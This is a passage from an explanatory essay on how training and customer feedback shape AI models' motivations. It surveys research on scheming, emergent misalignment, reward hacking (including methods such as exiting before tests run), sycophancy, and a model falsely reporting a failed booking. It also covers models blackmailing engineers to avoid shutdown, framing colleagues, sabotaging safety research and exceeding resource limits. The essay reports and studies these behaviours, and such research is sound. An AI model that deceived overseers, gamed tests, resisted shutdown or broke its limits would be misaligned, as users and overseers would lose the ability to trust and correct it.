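This depends on something weakening the old goal. If a part of the network has no effect on the output during training, its slope is zero and the formula above doesn't change it. It can still fade through weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one in 100,000, an unused weight halves after about 69,000 steps. With the smaller steps common in reinforcement learning, the fraction might be one in ten million, and halving would take about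 seven million steps. Updates made for other reasons may also overwrite the unused part, but they could just as well leave it working.

Carlsmith makes a related argument that schemers may perform slightly worse than models that value the task itself. Suppose two people stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he expects to be paid at the end. The one who loves it will probably be better at it, since all his habits and tastes concern bricks. If the same is true of models, schemers would earn slightly less reward, and customers might notice. Carlsmith gives the argument little weight because he finds it fairly speculative. He also notes that people have competing goals, such as sleep and pleasure, which complicate the comparison.

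### The starting model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, and developers often penalise the model for moving too far from that starting point. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, note that this makes reinforcement learning a form of Bayesian updating, with the reward as the evidence. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. In the ideal result, the odds between two possible actions are

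$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a')} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(a')} \, e^{(R(a) - R(a'))/\beta}$$

If two actions earn the same reward, training doesn't change the odds of the model choosing one over the other. To the extent that motivations behave like actions in this respect, a pretrained model that tends to act like a conscientious programmer will keep that tendency wherever conscientiousness scores as well as the alternatives.

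When rewards differ, the difference can quickly outweigh the model's initial preference. Suppose a model is 1,000 times as likely to report a faulty test as to trick it, but tricking it earns a reward of 1 and reporting it earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward multiplies the odds of tricking the test by about 22,000, so the model becomes about 22 times as likely to trick the test as to report it.

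Pretraining may not always favour good motivations. Human writing includes plenty of helpful professionals, but also many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 to explain such scheming in 2023, it gave a competent summary. A model can therefore consider scheming without having to invent the idea.

### The order of events

The ideal result assumes that training finds every action that would be rewarded, but a model has to try a trick before a reward can strengthen it. Suppose a training run includes 20 tasks with faulty tests, and the model makes 32 attempts at each. If it tries a trick that exploits the tests once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of never trying it in one pass through the tasks. Two runs with the same data and starting weights could therefore produce models with different motivations, because in one run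 the model happened to try the trick early and the reward then made it more common.

Penalties can have lasting effects too. A model that its developers catch cheating a few times early on may stop trying, and so never discover that subtler cheating would have been rewarded. Here path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of events, preserves the intended motivation, but it could equally preserve a bad one. If a model picks up a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, it may later realise that behaving well keeps training from changing that goal. Had it understood training first, it might have come to want the reward directly.

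Arguments about which finished model is simplest or fastest ignore all this. If the order of events matters a lot, they will predict poorly.

### Counting possible goals

The best-known argument that training will favour schemers is that far more of the possible models that score well are schemers, so without other information we should expect to get one. This argument doesn't rely on any particular bias in training. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward by collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to want the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run and still score well.

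Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this "strict" version, because it assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to pick any individual model. Someone who prefers Mexican food will probably eat it even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which says that because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously until someone shows why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

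He also gives a reason not to worry if scheming goals far outnumber the others. If they did so by $2^{100}$ to 1, and each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would make up the difference. Large training runs take far more steps than that. However, each of those steps has to favour the non-schemer for some reason, such as the time a schemer spends on extra thinking. If training favours neither, more of it doesn't reduce the schemers' numerical advantage.

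Belrose and Pope reject counting altogether. They show that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though the number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits and practically all of them give wrong answers to other sums. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can also reach bad solutions. They deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else, and the weights of these networks were often close to those of normal ones. Gradient descent avoids such solutions even though they are common.

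Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Manufacturers design dice so that each face comes up equally often, but nobody designed gradient descent to make every outcome equally likely. They also question whether a model contains a separate goal that one could swap for another. In their view, a goal is a human summary of many learned habits, so counting possible goals is like counting possible summaries.

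Let $n_S$ be the number of scheming solutions that fit the training data and $\bar p_S$ the average probability that the training procedure gives to each, with $n_N$ and $\bar p_N$ for the rest. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{n_S \, \bar p_S}{n_N \, \bar p_N}$$

Carlsmith's argument concerns the numbers $n$, and Belrose and Pope object that it leaves out the probabilities $\bar p$. The two can cancel, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' small networks. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$ while the probability of each falls as $2^{-K}$, so their standard network produced simple and complex functions about equally often. Schemers therefore gain no advantage from their numbers if they are numerous only because their goals take longer to specify, but the numbers still matter if many of those goals are as simple as the alternatives.

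Several people who commented on Belrose and Pope's post defended a weighted count of this kind. One argued that a rule that leaves the goal open, to be filled by whatever is in the network, is shorter than a rule that spells out helpfulness. Belrose replied that similar arguments use the wrong measure of simplicity. In her view, the relevant measure for a neural network is how often random starting weights produce each function, rather than how short a computer program for it would be.

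*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, explains the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how likely a random straight line between two points on the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the line's endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from anywhere inside the circle. A "random" line therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose it, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

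One commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The post's author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works.

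Scheming differs from memorising in a way that weakens Belrose and Pope's comparison with addition. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new sums, so a fresh test can expose it. A scheming assistant solves new programming problems as well as the task-driven one does, because good work serves its purpose there too. The success of neural networks on new examples therefore shows that gradient descent avoids memorisers, but it is little evidence about whether it avoids schemers.

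They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. To support an estimate that low, they need evidence that training disfavours schemers as well as a refutation of the counting argument. They briefly give two main reasons to think it does. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. They also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to react sharply to subtle cues. Both reasons have weakened since 2024. Models now do much of their reasoning in writing, where chains can be long, and a small change in input can change their behaviour sharply, as when a single sentence about a benchmark stopped most of Claude Fable 5.2's cheating.

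### How much the bias decides

If two motivations score exactly the same, inductive bias and luck must decide between them, and customers who see only the scores cannot influence the choice. It is harder to know how often such ties occur. The ratings-driven assistant scores higher wherever the reward is flawed, and the faulty-test example shows that this advantage can outweigh even a strong initial preference for honesty.

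Of the influences on which motivation training produces, the starting model has the best-understood mechanism. It matters even when scores aren't exactly tied, because a model can't learn tricks it never tries. Developers can also change it by choosing different pretraining data. In Carlsmith's estimates, the effects of simplicity and speed on goals look tiny and point in opposite directions. It is therefore reasonable to think that inductive bias matters more than customers do when scores are equal, but to remain unsure which motivation it favours. This uncertainty is enough to reject a confident prediction of schemers, but it doesn't support Belrose and Pope's 0.1% figure either.

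### Natural selection or selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, compare training with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI models to drift just as far from what their developers train them for. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is more an extended metaphor than an argument, with no clear premises and no theory that data could refute.

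Other critics say that selective breeding is the better comparison, because developers choose the training tasks and the rewards. Dogs bred to live with people mostly get on with them, which looks more encouraging than the example of humans, who evolved under selection for leaving descendants but often don't pursue that goal. But breeders, unlike gradient descent, have to wait for useful variation to appear. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes another way in which gradient descent differs from both breeding and natural selection. A genome has little room for detail, so evolution favours compact recipes, such as a general ability to search for ways to reach a simple goal. Today's networks have billions of weights, so they have much less need for compact recipes.

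None of these differences removes the problem of ties, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor once raised against the theory of natural selection. He argued that selection can't determine whether a frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots, because frogs with either aim catch the same food wherever the dots are flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet. That standard is sensible for a frog, but an AI model's behavior in unlikely situations matters too, because one of them could give the scheming assistant the chance it is waiting for.

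Gradient descent can also give a network concepts that no genome contains. A current language model can explain in detail what its developers want from it, and training can connect that knowledge to its choices, which is an advantage over breeding dogs. But the task-driven assistant and the scheming assistant both need that knowledge, the first to help and the second to pretend, so finding it in a model doesn't show which of the two training has produced.

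## What experiments show about the motivations training produces

Theory doesn't settle which motivation gradient descent tends to produce when several earn the same reward, but experiments can test this more directly. Researchers keep the rewarded behaviour nearly fixed, change something else, and watch how the trained models act in unfamiliar situations. If the models act differently there, something besides the rewarded behaviour must have shaped their motivations.

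Nobody seems to have run an experiment that compares the effects of customers' choices with those of training. The simulated token market varied prompts without changing the weights, and the experiments below vary the training but have no customers. We can still usually work out what a customer would have noticed. The researchers nearly always compare same-sized versions of a single network, so price per token and speed would hardly differ, and the customer would be left to compare scores.

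### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

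*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure code but has users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The teaching control is the more informative of the two. The two insecure datasets contain the same replies and differ only in the requests, so both models learned to write the same code. Yet only the model trained on requests that didn't ask for flaws started praising Nazis. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching replies make sense without malicious intent. A pattern that favours helping the user also favours giving a teacher flawed code, so training can strengthen that pattern. When the user hasn't asked for a flaw,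 the same pattern makes the flawed reply less likely, so training has to strengthen something else.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the control data can also produce some misalignment. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this teaching data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In GPT-4o the effect was tiny, at 0.3%. So for GPT-4.1, the teaching requests seem to have limited the bad disposition to certain contexts rather than preventing it altogether.

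A customer might have noticed that something was wrong with the original insecure-code models. A security review would have found the flaws in their code, though few customers pay for one. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was also only 47.4%, lower than GPT-4o's.

### Why the bad disposition spreads

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often learns something broader than how to give bad medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models, each given 168 prompts from outside the subject of its training. The models trained on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

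The narrow and the broad solution can both fit the training examples, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the two on efficiency and stability and found the broad one much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to bring the training error down, and stable if slightly disturbing the weights barely raises the error.

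Gradient descent tends to find efficient solutions, as it did in the network with two weights, where training from zero ended at the smallest weights that fit. A narrow solution presumably needs one change that favours bad advice and another that confines it to medicine, and the training examples never require the second. Which changes are small also depends on the starting model. Pretraining on human writing has probably already given the model a pattern for malicious characters, so a small change may be enough to activate it.

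Zhang and colleagues tried to make training produce a less harmful model by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, but found no run that learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. Their other results suggest that the starting model influences how harmful the fine-tuned model becomes. The starting model's internal activity on a question explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmlessly the fine-tuned model answered that question.

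They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. This makes emergent misalignment harder to interpret, because part of it may come from further training weakening a model's earlier safety training, which wouldn't require the model to acquire any new bad motivation.

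Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They alternately fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, this rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Measurement is another problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when the same answers were scored with a different AI judge or cut-off.

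These criticisms weaken claims about how large and lasting the effect is, but the insecure-code and teaching models still differ. The role of answer length is also an example of training data shaping a disposition through a feature nobody meant to teach.

The spreading also somewhat supports the commercial argument, because customers can notice a bad disposition much more easily when it appears in conversations about medicine, history and boredom than when it affects only a rare kind of request.

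### Misalignment that standard tests miss

However, commercial training data rarely consists only of bad examples, and mixing in good ones can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But when they moved the same questions to a maritime setting, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

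Training on insecure code had the same effect on a larger scale. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Training a fully misaligned model on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better than mixing them in, and reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%.

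A customer comparing scores would have seen nothing wrong with the recipe model. Heavy use might have exposed the problem with the insecure-code model, because many software developers wrap their requests in templates that look like code. But they would have found the problem only by using the model, and a customer who sent plain questions could have used it for years without trouble.

### Cheating on tests

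No company would deliberately train a product to write insecure code. Reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, is a more realistic danger because any flawed test can reward it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to trick the tests in the company's real programming training tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

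MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the system prompt during training to say that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they didn't develop the wider misalignment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, amounts to repeating the teaching control with reinforcement learning. The reward favours the same hack either way, but the disposition the model learns with it depends on how the context presents the hack.

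Outside replications have had mixed results on how reliable this is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The blog post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that their models consistently learned to hack, but misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. The prompt that invited hacking even had the highest average rate of misalignment. Replying to a comment on the post, one of the three researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

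Jose and Stastny got a clearer result. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. For example, the model could end the program before any test ran, or write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

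The researchers measured misalignment in simulated situations. In one, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop a monitoring system that would detect misalignment. An AI auditor also probed for deception and for cooperation with harmful requests. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The inoculated models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

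Both kinds of model cheated during training, so a customer who caught one cheating would have learned almost nothing about whether it would also frame a colleague. If customers had abandoned the models that cheated, they would have dropped the inoculated ones along with the rest, so their choices would not have selected against the wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on overall misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or inoculation.

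Other documents did change what the model learned. They linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model didn't already make, and training the model to cheat then also made its ethical answers more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, at least at the scale they tested. The result also shows that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how later training will change it.

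Inoculation may also leave some misalignment hidden. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious assistant. The resulting models mostly behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts, including one that told them to be direct and honest. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, training on the model's own replies, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

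### Good work that breaks the rules

Training can also teach the wrong thing when the reward is accurate. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes simulated tasks in which an agent can do the job within the stated rules but gets more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done, and the reward counts only the work.

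Shen trained a small Qwen model on such tasks in two ways, either for the work alone or with a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the record of an attempt showed a broken rule. If $V_s$ is the best reward available by breaking a rule and $V_c$ the best available without doing so, obeying pays when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

If the best rule-breaking attempt earns 0.9 and the best honest one earns 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 for breaking the rules makes the honest attempt earn more. Shen used a penalty of 1.

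Training for the work alone made the model more productive but also more likely to break the rules. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks tempted the model to do so, after 128 updates 97.9% of attempts on a task with a limited allowance ended in a profitable violation. On another task, where the reward came from test reports, the reported scores approached the maximum while the model did less actual repair work.

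The penalty's effect carried over to new kinds of work. Shen tested models trained on resource limits, with and without the penalty, on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed along the way. Both versions completed all the work, but the one trained with the penalty did so without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. A customer who measured only completed work would have scored them equally, and on the task with a limited allowance might have preferred the one trained without the penalty.

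The two models received different rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inductive bias. But it shows how much a developer can change without customers seeing any difference in output. The penalty worked because Shen's software recorded every violation, whereas a developer training models on real work would have to notice the violations first. The penalty also only partly repaired models that had already learned to break the rules.

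### Teaching reasons instead of actions

The experiments on insecure code and cheating change what a bad action means. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked at good actions and found that the accompanying explanation matters a great deal. Older Claude models sometimes behaved terribly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic researchers wrote thousands of scenarios with similar temptations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the assistant refusing. They then measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

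| Further training | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 3% |
| A larger set of replies with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The assistant makes the right choice in every example in the second and third rows, yet the third reduced misbehaviour far more. The trained behaviour did differ, because gradient descent also trains on the words of the explanation. But a customer who checked only what the assistant did would have seen no difference between the two sets of examples.

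The advice data worked as well as the largest dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In it, a user describes a dilemma and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice. The quality of that advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

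Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Anthropic's product Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, showed a similar pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models would have looked about equally safe if compared on blackmail alone.

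Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think the models had been falling back on expectations learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to a character it had learned to play.

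As with other safety tests, the models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it, but they might still have suspected it was a test. The improvement in the audits is some evidence that the models' motivations were better, but it doesn't prove it, because the audits, like the blackmail test, measure behaviour.

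Other researchers have found that this kind of training carries over less well to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs changed its behaviour in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it didn't extend to more realistic tests.

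These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test, and they needed many attempts to find data that worked better. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, and Kutasov and colleagues followed training on their documents with further training for harmlessness. They also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in tasks that encourage it. These results suggest that training can change dispositions far outside the situations it covers, but that developers can't yet rely on it to do so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the insides of its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

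Customers would probably have had trouble noticing even the successes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability, so a buyer looking only at ability scores would have missed most of the improvement. A careful buyer could, however, consult public benchmarks for these problems.

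### The same recipe with different random seeds

Models' dispositions can differ even when developers change nothing on purpose. Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples, and a "seed" determines those numbers. Researchers can change only the seed and compare the resulting models.

Dubiński and colleagues found the most dramatic differences when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on a dataset that gives the model, under one distinctive format, the tastes and biography of Adolf Hitler. During training, an inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies, and the inoculation failed in one. When a new system prompt asked for funny roleplay, some of the other nine never claimed to be Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time. Most of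 them had seemed nearly identical when tested without a system prompt.

Other results show smaller differences between training runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes training that was meant to change only a model's style but also made its answers more stereotyped. The measure of stereotyping rose with all three seeds, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. Testing one model twice moved the measure by only 0.013 points, so most of the spread probably came from training. Jose and Stastny's runs also varied, though every cheating model trained on the documents scored as more misaligned than every one trained without them.

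The size of a network may affect how much its random seed matters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and compared the probabilities they gave to each next token. The models first became more alike, then drifted apart. The larger models later slowly converged again, with the largest converging fastest, but the smaller ones never did. The study measured how models predict text, and nobody knows whether their motivations follow the same pattern. If they do, the motivations of the small networks that price competition favours would be less predictable.

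A good motivation can arise by chance, for example from the random seed used in training, and so may not carry over to the next model. Customers normally see only one run of each training recipe, so they can't tell whether they are rewarding a good recipe or a lucky seed.

A developer could benefit from the variation between seeds by training ten versions of a model, testing them all and releasing the best. But the tests would have to cover the right situations. A developer choosing among the ten roleplaying models could have released one that claims to be Hitler 90% of the time if none of its tests asked for a joke.

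## What happens when customer reactions become training data

Companies often record how customers react to particular answers, turn those reactions into rewards and train the next version of the model on them. This connects customers' judgments, which otherwise apply to whole products, to gradient descent, which adjusts individual weights. A customer's thumbs-up can then affect every weight that contributed to the answer.

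### From a reaction to a weight update

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, uses customers' reactions very directly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this becomes a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

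$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so a suggestion pays only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The policy gradient then adjusts each weight according to its contribution.

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The version it announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies about as many accepted suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and far fewer rejected ones. The model had learned from programmers' reactions when to suggest nothing, which it could hardly have learned from cancelled subscriptions.

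Chatbot companies often add a step. They train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would judge an answer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

1. Meta collects real conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and keeps a varied sample.
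2. Paid annotators compare two replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. The reward model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score. If the two scores are $r_c$ and $r_r$, its error is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability.
4. Other models learn from users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether a user will give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes.
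5. The chat models write several replies to each prompt. Gradient descent trains the next version to imitate the best-scoring ones, then uses the annotators' reward model for reinforcement learning.
6. Meta compares the new version with the old one on randomly chosen users for a week.

Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions that Meta released this way increased engagement. But Meta found predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate replies. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. Users also skip the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which favours long answers over questions.

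A reward model can also be wrong about what users like. The one Meta trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, a better rate than any successful version had. But in the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%.

A subscription renewal is much harder to use as a reward, because it doesn't show which of the month's answers led the user to renew. Nobody seems to have published an account of training directly on renewals. A prediction of whether the user will keep talking is probably the closest substitute.

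### Selection among a model's own answers

When every product shares a habit, customers can't select against it by choosing a different product, but training on their reactions can, because one model can give many different answers to the same prompt.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such training does to a habit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a prompt reveals that the user believes something false. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the answer's reward. In the ideal case, training changes the share of answers that endorse the belief by

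$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, e^{\kappa r})}{\mathrm{E}(e^{\kappa r})}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the starting model. The covariance and the average are taken over all the answers the starting model might give to that prompt. This has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with $e^{\kappa r}$ as the growth factor and possible answers in place of rival products.

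Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief in 20% of its answers, and those answers earn 0.1 more reward than the others. Training raises the share to 29% with $\kappa = 5$ and to 65% with $\kappa = 20$. If those answers earned 0.1 less instead, training would lower the share to 13% and 3%, respectively.

Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on what people reward. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, a penalty for agreeing. To apply this penalty, however, a developer has to recognise which answers endorse a false belief.

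Customer feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models that had only been through pretraining, although a later test didn't find it in OpenAI's. The paper also cites a study of 11 models, which in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The human preference datasets in that study rewarded this behaviour.

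### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on customers' reactions is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's main account of the failure, explains that reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

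An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what the main signal rewards. Suppose it gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.7(1 - w) + 0.9w > 1.0(1 - w) + 0.5w$$

which is true once $w$ exceeds about 43%. A small increase in the weight of the clicks can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

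OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the release. In A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

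The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

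User feedback both contributed to the problem and helped reveal it. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and one flattering answer can be pleasant. The pattern becomes easier to see over many conversations, or when users compare notes. The episode lasted only a few days, which supports the commercial argument, although about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But the flattery was easy to see once people looked for it, and OpenAI could go back to an older version. A hidden motivation might not be so easy to detect or reverse.

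OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

### Training on simulated users

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback by simulating the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from a second model that played the users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of their sight, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage users to give in.

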